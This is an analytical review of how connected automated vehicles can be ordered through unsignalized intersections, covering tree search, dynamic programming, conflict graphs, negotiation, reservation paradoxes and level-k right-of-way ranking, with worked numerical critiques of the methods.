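Tree search builds an order one vehicle at a time. The first branches are the vehicles that could go first, the next are those that could follow, and each complete path is one order. Monte Carlo tree search samples some of these paths, scores them, and then samples more often from the branches that have scored well. The planner can stop the search at any time and use the best order found so far.

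In 2019, Xu, Zhang, Li and Li combined this search with simple rules. According to Pei and colleagues, the method finds a nearly optimal order in limited time, but there is no proof of how far from the optimum it might be. Simulations by Xu, Cassandras and colleagues suggest that in moderate traffic, simply inserting each new vehicle into the existing order may be good enough.

### An exact order in milliseconds

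Pei and colleagues used dynamic programming to find the optimal order without enumerating every order. Dynamic programming solves a problem in stages and keeps only the best way to reach each intermediate state. If the planner has placed two vehicles from lane 1 and one from lane 2, the orders 1-2-1 and 2-1-1 both end with lane 1 and leave the same vehicles still to cross. Only the one that finishes sooner can be part of the best complete order, so the planner can discard the other.

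A state consists of the number of vehicles already placed from each lane and the lane that went last. For 20 vehicles, five in each lane, there are 4,321 states instead of 11.7 billion orders. Vehicles on opposite approaches complicate this because they can often cross together, in which case the entry time of one does not depend on the other. Pei and colleagues handle this by allowing a group of vehicles that do not conflict to enter in one step.

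They prove that the computing work grows as the number of vehicles raised to a power between four and six. In their tests, computing an order for 24 vehicles took 21 milliseconds, and for up to 18 vehicles the clearing time was exactly the same as with full enumeration. They also simulated ten minutes of continuous traffic, replanning whenever a new vehicle arrived. At 400 vehicles per hour per lane, their method let 231 vehicles cross, compared with 230 under strict order of arrival. At 600, it let 382 cross, compared with 258, an increase of 48%.

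The result assumes that every vehicle is a CAV, that nobody changes lane within the last 250 m, and that each approach has a single lane. Right turns are left out, although Pei and colleagues expect them to be easy to add. The number of lanes matters most, because the state has to include a count for each lane. With 24 vehicles in four lanes there are 8,233 states, while the same number spread evenly over twelve lanes gives about 4.3 million by the same counting method.

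"Optimal" here also means that the last vehicle enters as early as possible, which may not minimise total delay. To do that, the planner would have to store more information about each state, because a partial order that finishes later may have caused less delay so far.

### Conflict graphs

*Conflict-free Cooperation Method* describes the same task as a graph, in which each vehicle is a point and a line joins any two that cannot cross together. Some lines have a fixed direction because one vehicle is behind the other in its lane or is too far away to catch up. For the other lines, either vehicle can go first. The planner then sorts the vehicles into layers. All vehicles in a layer cross at once, so fewer layers mean a shorter clearing time.

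The first of the two ordering methods takes vehicles in order of arrival. It puts each one in the earliest layer that comes after every vehicle it has to follow and contains no vehicle it conflicts with. An older version put each vehicle behind all the earlier arrivals it conflicted with, even if there was room in front of them. In an example with seven vehicles, the newer version moves one vehicle from the third layer to the first, but both versions need four layers.

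The second method ignores order of arrival and starts from the opposite graph, which joins vehicles that can cross together. A clique is a set of points in which every pair is joined, so all the vehicles in a clique can form one layer. The planner looks for the smallest number of cliques that covers every vehicle. In the seven-vehicle example, it needs three: vehicles 1, 4, 5 and 6; vehicles 2 and 7; and vehicle 3. The largest clique goes first so that fewer vehicles have to wait. If this order places a vehicle before the one in front of it in its lane, the planner swaps the two, which works because all vehicles in a lane make the same movement.

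Finding the exact minimum number of cliques took more than a second for 10 vehicles and more than 32 GB of memory for 11, so the researchers use a quick approximation. Over 100 runs with 10 vehicles, the average number of layers was 4.47 with the first method, 4.41 with the approximate clique method and 4.35 with the exact one. With 50 vehicles, average clearing time fell from 69.9 s with the older version to 46.2 s with the first method and 46.05 s with the clique method. The clique method's main advantage was fuel savings of 27%, compared with 20% for the first method, because fewer vehicles had to brake or wait.

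These figures suggest that most of the improvement comes from filling gaps that a cruder rule leaves empty. Further searching makes little difference to clearing time. Both methods took about 0.6 s to compute an order for 50 vehicles, roughly 24 times as long as for 10.

The paper also claims that finding the fewest layers is NP-complete, which would mean that no known method solves it quickly in every case. The proof converts the ordering problem into a clique problem, but this only shows that ordering is no harder than finding cliques. Proving that it is as hard would require converting any clique problem into an ordering problem. Pei and colleagues' method solves at least one realistic version of the problem quickly and exactly.

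Most of these methods assume that vehicles are already in the correct lane. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation Method of Connected and Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, drop this assumption by dividing the approach to the intersection into two zones. In the first, a coordinator assigns each vehicle a place in a suitable lane and plans collision-free paths to those places. In the second, vehicles may not change lanes, and the clique method sets the passing order. The drawback is that vehicles must be coordinated over a longer stretch of road.

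### Orders that the vehicles work out themselves

Vehicles can also settle the order without a central coordinator. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* shows that vehicles exchanging messages directly can keep many of the benefits of reservation in light to moderate traffic. In later schemes, vehicles can negotiate about more things.

*Game-theory-inspired hierarchical distributed control strategy for cooperative intersection considering priority negotiation* (2021) divides control into three layers. In the first, the vehicles negotiate priority by looking for the most efficient Pareto-optimal order, meaning one where no vehicle could be made better off without making another worse off. In the second, they bargain over their actions based on those priorities. In the third, each vehicle uses model predictive control to plan a few seconds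 ahead, which keeps its motion comfortable and within the vehicle's limits.

Pareto-optimality alone rules out few passing orders. All five orders in the five-vehicle example are Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps one vehicle delays another. The first layer therefore chooses among them mainly by efficiency. The researchers tested the strategy with real control hardware connected to simulated traffic. One test case compared it with a Nash game and a greedy method under fixed priorities, and the other compared negotiated priorities with fixed ones. They report better traffic efficiency without loss of safety, but two cases are too few to show how the strategy would perform in varied traffic.

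Varma, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks*, borrow from opinion dynamics, the mathematics of how people in a group influence one another's views. Each vehicle has an "opinion" *z* between 0 (yield) and 1 (go), with 0.5 as the neutral value. Once the vehicle is within 15 m of the centre of the intersection, *z* changes according to

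0.1 d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + ½(1 + tanh(*uI*)),

with time in seconds. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so *z* moves towards 1 if *I* is large and positive and towards 0 if it is large and negative. The influence *I* falls when a vehicle on a conflicting path commits to going and rises when such a vehicle commits to yielding. Committed vehicles on paths that do not conflict have a smaller effect. The factor *u* strengthens the reaction close to the intersection and when *z* is already far from neutral.

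While a vehicle is undecided, a higher *z* makes it approach faster. At 5 m from the centre it has to decide. It gives priority to earlier arrivals and compares the period in which it would cross with the periods of conflicting vehicles that have already committed to going. If any overlap is shorter than 0.6 s, it goes. Otherwise it yields until the other vehicle has left. (Merging vehicles use a separate test with a margin of 1.5 s.)

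Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this test alone determines the decision, whatever the value of *z*. Opinions affect only how fast vehicles approach, so the scheme is closer to first come, first served without a manager than its name suggests. Allowing any overlap also leaves less room for error than forbidding it, although the period covers the whole central area, so two vehicles there at once may still be well apart.

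They simulated all 81 combinations of movements for four vehicles without a collision, and give times for three cases.

| Case | Last vehicle leaves under first come, first served (s) | Last vehicle leaves with opinion dynamics (s) |
|---|---|---|
| All four turn left | 22.20 | 22.25 |
| Mixed movements | 17.09 | 17.20 |
| The same, with one vehicle starting 1 m closer | 17.09 | 12.50 |

Varma and colleagues claim an advantage in every case with a real conflict, but the table shows it in only one. In that case, a vehicle found a gap and crossed before its turn. Since moving one vehicle by a metre changed the result by almost 5 s, only an average over many random arrivals could show whether the method is usually faster. The three cases do show that four vehicles can cross without a coordinator and lose almost no time compared with first come, first served.

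### When signals do better

Reservations can perform worse than traffic signals. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) constructs two examples in which the protocol favours vehicles on a local road over those on a much busier main road, and so increases total delay.

This can happen because only the front vehicle in each lane can compete for a reservation. A new arrival on a quiet side road reaches the front almost at once, while vehicles that have waited longer on the arterial may still be stuck in the queue. Suppose 30 vehicles per minute arrive on the arterial and 6 on the side road, again with gaps of 1.5 s and 3 s. If each side-road vehicle crosses alone as soon as it reaches the front, the arterial can send only 22 vehicles per minute, and its queue grows by 8 every minute. A signal that holds the side-road vehicles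 and releases all six together once a minute leaves room for 32 arterial vehicles per minute. Real signals also lose time when the lights change, but here the gain from batching outweighs some lost time.

A third example involves route choice. Drivers pick the route that is quickest for themselves, so reservations that favour a side road give more of them a reason to use it. Levin and colleagues show that these selfish choices can lead to queues of any length. Reservations also did worse than signals in two realistic networks, but much better than signals on the downtown Austin grid, where intersecting roads are more alike. This helps to explain Dresner and Stone's excellent results, which came from evenly spread traffic at a single intersection.

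Several replies have followed, some from the same researchers. Levin (2017), in *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles*, blames the protocol of requests and refusals for much of the inefficiency in earlier simulations. In his alternative, AIM*, the manager assigns reservations itself and can therefore consider several vehicles together. Levin's dissertation (2017) also contains a backpressure policy, which takes queues into account and belongs to the same family as max-pressure signal control.

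Auctions help for a similar reason. Levin and Boyles, in *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, found that much of their benefit over first come, first served came from a random effect that gave longer queues a larger share of the capacity, rather than from differences in how much people valued their time. *Optimal Placement of Reservation-Based Intersections in Urban Networks* instead looks for the best mix of signals and reservations across a city.

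The paradoxes are therefore a strong objection to first come, first served at intersections where one road is busier than the other, but not to coordination in general. A planner that minimises total delay would not keep interrupting the busy road for single vehicles, though it would need a limit on waiting times to protect side-road traffic. The route-choice problem is harder to dismiss, because no method that treats each intersection separately can detect it.

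### Central and distributed computing

Recent results have made computing time a weaker reason to accept a poor passing order or avoid a central planner. For two vehicles, Akbari and Thunberg's map shows a safe crossing as a line that avoids a rectangle. Each further vehicle would add a dimension to the map, but in December 2025 Akbari and Thunberg showed how to use only two-dimensional maps. They plan the first two vehicles, then treat progress along the resulting line as a single coordinate, as if the pair were one vehicle. A second map combines this coordinate with the third vehicle, and so on, so *N* vehicles need *N* − 1 maps.

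The result depends on the sequence in which the planner adds the vehicles. For eight vehicles, trying all 20,160 sequences that matter took about ten minutes. Joining the vehicles in pairs, and then joining the pairs, left 315 possibilities, which took 15 s to try and gave a result less than 1% longer. Adding the vehicles in sequence was also fast enough to test about 170 random sequences in 5 s, and the best of these was consistently close to the best of all 20,160.

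With 20 vehicles, computing a single random sequence took 0.047 s on average, compared with 1.93 s for an integer programme. The vehicles then crossed in 136 s instead of 288 s, at a top speed of only 3 m/s. The shorter computing time is convincing, especially as the new method ran in ordinary Python code. The shorter crossing time is less convincing, because the integer programme treated overlapping conflict areas as separate resources and made vehicles wait even when there was room. With the same conflict areas and the same objective, an exact solver could not do worse than an approximate method.

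A central planner can find a good order for about 20 vehicles in well under a tenth of a second. Distributed control still works when the roadside equipment fails. At a single intersection of moderate size, this is a stronger reason to use it than Varma and colleagues' argument that centralised methods scale badly. Vehicles could also run one of the fast central methods on board, as long as they all have the same data. The table compares the main options.

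| Method | Information needed | Computing time | Quality of the order | If the coordinator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served reservation | One request and the existing reservations | At most two simulated crossings per request | Good in balanced traffic, poor where a side road meets a busy one | Vehicles without a reservation stop |
| Batching by stream | Vehicles waiting in each stream | Negligible | High capacity, but longer gaps between turns | Vehicles need a fallback rule |
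| Integer programming | Paths and earliest arrival times of all vehicles | 1.93 s for 20 vehicles in one test | Best for the chosen objective, if the solver finishes | Vehicles need a fallback rule |
| Tree search | The same | As long as the designer allows | Usually close to the best, without a guarantee | Vehicles need a fallback rule |
| Conflict graph, approximate | The same | About 0.6 s for 50 vehicles | Within 3% of the fewest layers for 10 vehicles | Vehicles need a fallback rule |
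| Dynamic programming | The same | 0.021 s for 24 vehicles | Shortest clearing time, with one lane per approach | Vehicles need a fallback rule |
| Series of flat maps | Paths and conflict areas of all vehicles | 0.047 s for 20 vehicles | Close to the best in small tests | Vehicles need a fallback rule |
| Opinion dynamics | Positions, movements and commitments of nearby vehicles | Small, and shared among the vehicles | Like first come, first served in two of three cases | No coordinator, but vehicles still depend on each other's messages |

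## Using depth of reasoning as a right-of-way rank

Most of the methods above compute a passing order directly. Another approach gives each vehicle or stream a reasoning level *k*, the number of steps it takes in reasoning about what the others will do, and derives the order from the differences between levels. Economists introduced such levels to describe how people think when they play games. *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Hang and colleagues, 2023) uses *k* as a right-of-way rank, so that a planner can search for the set of ranks with the best total result.

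### Level-k reasoning

In one guessing game, several people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks at random, so level-0 players average about 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks about 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the only Nash equilibrium, but a player who picks 0 can lose if the others stop after one or two steps.

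In general, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, and a level-*k* player chooses the best response on the assumption that the others are at level *k* − 1. Each prediction therefore depends on a simpler one, down to the level-0 rule, which needs no prediction. Two players above level 0 cannot both be right about each other, because each assumes that the other is one level lower.

Li, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Interactions at Unsignalized Intersections*, applied the idea of depth of reasoning to driving and used it to build a controller for an autonomous vehicle. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, extended the model from two vehicles to many, and from one intersection to a network. The extended model was meant to simulate traffic for testing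 autonomous vehicles, so it had to produce conflicts as well as smooth crossings.

Let *ζ*ᵢ(*k*) be the path, including speeds, that vehicle *i* plans at level *k*, and let *ζ*₋ᵢ(*k* − 1) be the paths of all the other vehicles at the level below. Then, for *k* = 1, 2 and so on,

*ζ*ᵢ(*k*) = the path *ζ* that maximises *R*ᵢ(*ζ*, *ζ*₋ᵢ(*k* − 1)).

The reward *R*ᵢ includes a large penalty for a predicted collision, a smaller one for coming too close, and small rewards for progress and speed. At level 0, the vehicle maximises the same reward but treats all other vehicles as standing still. The planner computes level 0 for every vehicle first, then level 1, and so on.

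In Tian and colleagues' version, a vehicle chooses every 0.25 s from six actions, such as accelerating, braking hard or steering left. It plans four steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Six actions over four steps give 1,296 possible sequences. For three vehicles, levels 0 to 2 require nine such searches, or 11,664 sequences, whereas comparing every joint plan would require checking about 2.2 billion. The plan covers only one second, but the vehicles travel at no more than 5 m/s and can stop within that time.

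### Two vehicles at levels 0 and 1

Suppose again that A and B are on crossing paths and would arrive together.

| Level of A | Level of B | A's prediction | B's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B stands still | A stands still | Both go and collide |
| 0 | 1 | B stands still | A goes | A goes first, B waits |
| 1 | 0 | B goes | A stands still | B goes first, A waits |
| 1 | 1 | B goes | A goes | Both wait |

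A level-0 vehicle assumes that the other vehicle will stay where it is, outside the conflict area, so it finds its own path clear and goes. Replanning does little to prevent a conflict, because the other vehicle is not in the way until both have entered the area. A level-1 vehicle predicts this behaviour and plans its own motion accordingly. When two level-1 vehicles meet, both stop at the edge of the conflict area, and neither starts again as long as each predicts that the other is about to go.

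Unequal levels can therefore select one of the two safe equilibria in the go-or-yield game between A and B. Behaviour alternates at higher levels: a level-2 vehicle goes because it predicts that the other will wait, so a level-3 vehicle waits. This makes the level *k* an awkward rank, because level 1 gives way to both level 0 and level 2, but vehicles at levels 0 and 2 both go and collide.

With two conflicting streams, a planner can avoid the problem by using only levels 0 and 1. With three mutually conflicting streams, at least two must have levels that are both odd or both even, and the recursion cannot separate them. For *k* to work as a rank here, each vehicle has to plan around the paths of every lower level, instead of assuming that all other vehicles are at level *k* − 1. Then *k* is just the planning order, in which level 0 goes first, level 1 plans around it, and level 2 plans around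 both.

### Failures by pairing

Tian and colleagues simulated level-1 vehicles, which behave cautiously in their model, and level-2 vehicles, which behave aggressively. In examples with three vehicles, one level-2 and two level-1 vehicles crossed without trouble at a four-way intersection, a T-junction and a roundabout. Three level-2 vehicles collided at all three layouts, and three level-1 vehicles got stuck at the T-junction. The researchers chose the starting positions to bring out these differences.

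They then ran 2,000 simulations from random starting positions for each combination, and counted how often the vehicle under study neither collided nor got stuck. It failed most often when every vehicle was at level 2, and succeeded most often when it was at level 1 and the others were at level 2, or the reverse. Failures became more common as the number of vehicles rose, whatever the pairing, and were rarest at the roundabout. These results agree with the reasoning for two vehicles, except that equal levels often cause no failure, because vehicles starting at random may not reach the conflict area at the same time.

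The model also reproduced two real encounters at a T-junction, with one vehicle at level 2 and the rest at level 1. This is weak evidence that drivers reason in levels, since the researchers presumably chose the levels that fitted. Average speeds were lower in the model than in the real traffic, partly because the model limited speed to 5 m/s.

### Estimating another vehicle's level

A vehicle that does not know another's level can infer it from what the other does. Tian and colleagues' planner keeps a probability for each level and updates it every 0.25 s:

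1. It works out what the other vehicle would do at level 1 and at level 2.
2. If the two predictions are the same, the observation carries no information and the probabilities stay as they are.
3. If they differ, the planner finds the level whose prediction is closer to the action it observed, and raises that level's probability from *P* to 0.4*P* + 0.6.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and plans as if the more likely level were the true one.

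If both levels start at 0.5 and the other vehicle accelerates as level 2 would, the figure for level 2 rises to 0.8 while that for level 1 stays at 0.5. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives level 2 a probability of 62%. After three such observations it is 74%. One contrary observation then reduces it to 51%, and a second makes level 1 more likely. Even from near certainty, two contrary observations in a row reverse the estimate. The planner can therefore correct a mistake within half a second, but two misleading movements can also make a correct estimate wrong.

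The researchers tested this adaptive vehicle on a simulated road system with four intersections, based on part of Los Angeles. It did better overall than a simpler controller that gave way to any vehicle on a crossing path within 14 m. It was also less sensitive than a vehicle with a fixed level to whether the surrounding traffic was cautious or aggressive. But it had an advantage in this test, because the other vehicles followed the same level-1 and level-2 models that it was choosing between. It still sometimes got stuck. At a roundabout entrance, it and a cautious vehicle gave way to each other for so long that the researchers counted the run as a deadlock.

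More fundamentally, waiting does not always reveal a driver's character. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compared a similar estimator with a model that takes priority from traffic rules. In one simulation, three vehicles arrived together from the south, east and north. The rules gave priority to the northern vehicle, then the eastern one, then the southern one. The eastern vehicle waited for the northern one. The southern vehicle, which used the estimator, took this as a sign of a cautious driver and crossed ahead of the eastern vehicle. The eastern vehicle lost its turn because it had obeyed the rules, though it adapted in time to avoid a collision.

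### A description of drivers or an instruction to vehicles

In that simulation, the estimator used *k* to describe how a driver reasons, a description that can be checked against the driver's behaviour. Fang and colleagues instead have a planner assign *k* as an instruction, so how a driver would naturally reason does not matter. As with any rank, conflicting streams need different levels, and every vehicle must work from the same assignment.

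Tian and colleagues base their claim that people most often reason at levels 1 and 2 on Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiments with two-person guessing games, and on the same economists' later work with Iriberri on coordination games. Wang, Li and Zhao (2020), in *Research on Intelligent Traffic Control Methods at Intersections Based on Game Theory*, cite related evidence from games in which players take turns. In several well-known games, only about 6% of subjects chose the solution found by reasoning backward from the end of the game all the way to the start. People came closer to it in shorter games and with practice.

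It seems plausible that drivers also rarely reason beyond two steps, in which case a program that predicts them needs only a few levels. But the experiments did not involve driving, and most drivers have far more practice at intersections than laboratory subjects have at an unfamiliar game. How a driver at a given level behaves also depends on what level 0 does. If level 0 always gives way, level 1 goes and level 2 gives way, the reverse of what they do if level 0 always goes. So even if researchers find that people reason to level 2, they can't tell how those people will drive without also knowing what level 0 behaviour their reasoning starts from.

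Drivers may not keep to one level of reasoning. *Act to Reason* (2021) models drivers who can change level during an encounter, and reports more realistic behaviour in a highway merge than with fixed levels. Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, argue that a small set of separate levels can be too restrictive for predicting how people drive, and replace it with a continuous range of behaviour.

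None of this limits the number of ranks a planner can assign. A computer can work through a third or fourth step of reasoning as readily as the first, and the number of ranks it needs depends on which streams conflict. Suppose that, at a four-way intersection where traffic drives on the right, northbound and eastbound vehicles are going straight on while southbound and westbound vehicles are turning left. All four streams conflict with one another, so ranking them without ties takes four ranks, from 0 to 3.

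Fang and colleagues give each stream its own *k* to prevent collisions and deadlock, but then cap *k* at 2 on the grounds that people seldom reason further. Applied to these four streams, the cap would leave two tied at rank 2, and something else, such as the motion planner, would have to keep their vehicles apart. The human limit has some bearing on ranks in mixed traffic, where a person has to anticipate what a CAV will do. "That car is letting me go" is probably easier to recognise than a place in a chain of four. This is a reason to make the CAV's movements easy to read, but a planner can do that without giving two conflicting streams the same rank.

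Wang, Li and Zhao separate depth of reasoning from priority. Their vehicles decide in queue order, where emergency vehicles can have higher priority, and *k* measures only how far each vehicle looks ahead. In their simulations, level 1 performed better than level 0, and higher levels performed about as well as level 1. The paper does not report the size of these differences. If the result holds more generally, one step of anticipation brings most of the benefit when the order is set separately.

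Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explicitly aim to turn level-k from a description of people into a planning method. Every vehicle starts with a cautious level-0 plan. The program assigns each vehicle to level 1 or 2 according to how complex its conflicts are, and level-2 vehicles plan around level-1 vehicles. In simulations with four vehicles turning left, there were no collisions, compared with a 10.7% collision rate for ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, and crossing took 5.3 s instead of 8.5 s. With eight vehicles, there were again no collisions, and 95.3% of vehicles got through, compared with 65.1%.

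Lin and colleagues attribute this safety to the levels, arguing that each level inherits the safety margins of the one below. This seems doubtful, because a vehicle choosing its best response has more reason to go when it predicts that its neighbours will be cautious. Two levels also cannot settle every conflict in the eight-vehicle test, which includes the four mutually conflicting streams above. The planner separately rejects any action that it predicts would lead to a collision, which may explain much of the safety. The paper mentions ten trials for the four-vehicle case. If those were independent runs, a method with a true collision rate of 26% per run would still avoid a collision in all ten about one time in twenty.

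An explicit priority order serves the same purpose as a rank without the problem of odd and even levels. Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, have each vehicle order all the vehicles under Japanese right-of-way rules and work out everyone's best acceleration in that order. But each vehicle keeps its own version of the order, and one that ignores the law puts itself first. When four vehicles arrive from four directions, the rules may not determine which goes first, and all four can stop. The researchers break the deadlock by letting each stopped vehicle accelerate with a probability of 25% at each time step. If all four apply this rule in the same time step, there is a 42% chance that exactly one moves and a 26% chance that two or more do. CAVs that all receive the same complete order by radio do not need this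 randomisation.

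## Finding the level assignment that serves the whole intersection best

Once levels work as ranks, each stream must be assigned one. Fang and colleagues' program tries every permitted assignment, predicts how the vehicles would move under each, and keeps the one with the highest total score. They call this the NCL game because it combines a normalised cooperative game with level-k reasoning. They released the method as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* in May 2024.

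### A search every tenth of a second

A level assignment gives each traffic stream one level, and every vehicle in the stream uses it. Level 0 has the strongest right of way. Every 0.1 s, the program goes through five steps:

1. It lists the possible level assignments.
2. For each assignment, it plans a path for every vehicle, starting with level 0 and working upwards.
3. It calculates each vehicle's average distance to its destination along the planned path. A vehicle that keeps moving has a shorter average than one that waits.
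4. It adds up the inverses of these distances, with a correction for turning vehicles. The sum is the assignment's score.
5. It picks the assignment with the highest score, and each CAV follows its planned path until the next search.

Without the correction, the score of an assignment *k* is

*O*(*k*) = Σ 1/*d̄*ᵢ(*k*),

where *d̄*ᵢ(*k*) is the average distance for vehicle *i*. Suppose vehicle A would average 20 m from its destination if it went first and 30 m if it waited, while B would average 25 m and 32 m. Putting A first scores 1/20 + 1/32 = 0.081, and putting B first scores 1/30 + 1/25 = 0.073, so A goes first.

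The paths come from a lattice planner, a common type of motion planner that generates many candidate paths and picks one. It describes a vehicle's position by its distance along the lane and its sideways offset, samples different planning periods and steering limits, and fits a smooth curve to each. It then picks the collision-free curve with the highest reward. To save time, it starts with a small sample and enlarges it only if no candidate works. If it still finds none, the simulation stops, whereas a vehicle on a real road would need an emergency manoeuvre. Fang and colleagues do not report how often the simulation stopped for this reason.

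### How many assignments there are

The preprint gives the number of assignments in permutation notation, which most naturally means the number of ordered pairs of streams, or *n*(*n* − 1) for *n* streams. The cap on levels leads to the same number. Each stream starts with a different level, but the program then lowers every level above 2 to 2, so assignments differ only in which stream has level 0 and which has level 1. If streams could share levels freely, there would be 81 assignments for four streams and 6,561 for eight, so the ordered-pair reading is probably right.

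| Streams | Level assignments | Complete orders of the streams | Streams at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| 6 | 30 | 720 | 4 |
| 8 | 56 | 40,320 | 6 |

With eight streams, the program tries 56 assignments instead of 40,320 because it leaves six streams tied at level 2. *Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses an example intersection with eight vehicles, four turning left and four going straight on. Each vehicle conflicts with four others, so there are 16 conflicts in all. If each vehicle is its own stream, levels 0 and 1 settle seven or eight of these conflicts. The other eight or nine stay unsettled because they are between streams tied at level 2.

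A fixed order of streams could break these ties. *Priority Coordination Games*, where the vehicle with the higher level goes first, uses a rule of this kind when two vehicles tie. The rule must rank all the streams in a single order. If stream 1 goes before stream 2, 2 before 3 and 3 before 1, three tied vehicles, one from each stream, have no consistent order.

Fang and colleagues do not describe a tie-breaking rule, but repeating the search reduces the need for one. Once the leading stream has cleared, two of the remaining streams get levels 0 and 1, so a tie matters only if the tied vehicles would otherwise reach the same conflict area at the same time. In that case, the lattice planner presumably has to keep them apart.

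Fang and colleagues give no computing times, so it is also unclear how large an intersection the method can handle in real time. With eight streams of one vehicle each, 56 assignments require 448 planned paths. A single processor would have to plan each path in about 0.2 ms to finish in 0.1 s. The later level-k tree search by Lin and colleagues took 61 ms on average in its eight-vehicle test, without trying alternative assignments. Repeating that calculation for 56 assignments would take more than three seconds. A lattice planner with a small sample may be much faster, so the comparison suggests only that computing time depends on the planner as well as the number of assignments.

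### Streams instead of vehicles

The five-vehicle example has two streams, so there are only two assignments. Total delay is 8 s if the A vehicles have level 0 and B has level 1, and 10 s if the levels are reversed. Neither assignment can produce the three orders that put B between A vehicles, but all of them are worse. A search that minimised total delay would therefore find the best order here.

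The program can miss the best order when that order splits a stream. Suppose a fifth A vehicle, A5, would arrive at 10.5 s. The best plan is to let A1 to A4 cross, send B through at 8 s, and have A5 enter at 11 s, half a second late, for a total delay of 8.5 s. But if the A stream has level 0, A5 does not slow down for B. B needs a gap of 6 s, and the gap between A4 and A5 is 5.5 s, so B has to wait until 13.5 s. Giving B level 0 instead causes a total delay of 10 s. The program would select this assignment, although its total delay is 18% longer than the best plan's.

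A level-1 vehicle can still use a gap between level-0 vehicles if the gap is already long enough. But because each level applies to a whole stream, the program can't have just one vehicle in the leading stream make room. The program searches again every 0.1 s, so it could let A1 to A4 through and then switch the levels in B's favour. It would not plan that switch in advance, though, because it scores each assignment as if it would last for the whole planned path.

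### What the score measures

*Priority Coordination Games* shows that no level assignment can change the total number of waits, counting one wait for each conflicting vehicle that a vehicle lets through. In every conflict, exactly one of the two vehicles waits for the other, so the total always equals the number of conflicts. In the original five-vehicle example, B conflicts with each of the four A vehicles, so there are always four waits. If B goes first, each A vehicle waits for B, and if B goes last, it waits for all four.

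Searching for the best assignment is useful because waits differ in length. If they were all equally long, every assignment would cause the same total delay. The length of a wait depends on when vehicles arrive, how many are close behind, and how often right of way changes from one road to another. The score therefore has to measure lost time accurately.

Fang and colleagues chose inverse distance because it outperformed other measures in their experiments, but they do not publish that comparison. Inverse distance gives far more weight to vehicles near their destination. Moving a vehicle from 11 m to 10 m away adds 0.0091 to the score, while moving it from 41 m to 40 m adds 0.0006, about one fifteenth as much. This helps because a vehicle already well on its way is less likely to lose its turn to one that has just appeared. But the result can depend on where the planner places the destination.

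The five-vehicle example shows the effect. Suppose all five vehicles go straight on at 12 m/s and each has already incurred its full delay, and consider their positions at 0 s instead of an average over the planned path. If B goes first, each A vehicle is 30 m further back than it would be without B. If B goes last, B is 96 m further back.

| Destination beyond the entry to the conflict area | Score with B first | Score with B last | Order chosen |
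|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.101 | 0.098 | B first, total delay 10 s |
| 40 m | 0.065 | 0.067 | B last, total delay 8 s |

Moving the destination by 20 m reverses the choice without changing anyone's delay. The differences in score are small, and averages over real planned paths would give different numbers. Still, the system optimum that Fang and colleagues find is the best assignment under this score, which may not have the lowest total delay. No term in the score grows with waiting time, so the score does not prevent vehicles on a minor road from waiting indefinitely.

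### The correction for turning vehicles

Fang and colleagues wanted the score to reflect that vehicles going straight on usually have priority over turning ones. They estimated the size of this effect from video of human drivers at the intersection of Xianxia Road and Jianhe Road in Shanghai. They looked for encounters with a post-encroachment time (PET) below 3 s and retained 79 of 131. From the encounters between a turning vehicle and one going straight on, they fitted a logistic model, a standard way of estimating a probability from measurements:

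ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0.0925*d*_turn − 0.1332*d*_straight + 2.35.

Here *p* is the probability that the vehicle going straight on crosses first, and the two distances are the vehicles' initial distances to their destinations, in metres. If both are 30 m away, the right-hand side is 1.13 and *p* is 76%. The odds are even when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

*d*_turn = 1.44*d*_straight − 25.4.

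A turning vehicle therefore has an even chance against a vehicle 30 m from its destination when it is 17.8 m from its own, a lead of about 12 m.

To use this in the score, the program has to convert a turning vehicle's distance into the equivalent distance for a vehicle going straight on. A turning vehicle at 17.8 m should count like one going straight on at 30 m. Rearranging the equation gives the conversion

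(*d*_turn + 25.4)/1.44.

The preprint's objective instead has 1/(1.44*d* − 25.4) for turning vehicles, where it labels *d* as the distance of a vehicle going straight on. Taken literally, the formula converts this equivalent distance back into the turning vehicle's own, which cancels the correction. If *d* is the turning vehicle's own distance, the correction works in the wrong direction, as the table shows.

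| Distance to destination (m) | Weight going straight on | Turning, preprint's formula | Turning, rearranged formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.294 | 0.032 |
| 18 | 0.056 | 1.92 | 0.033 |
| 15 | 0.067 | −0.263 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.100 | −0.091 | 0.041 |

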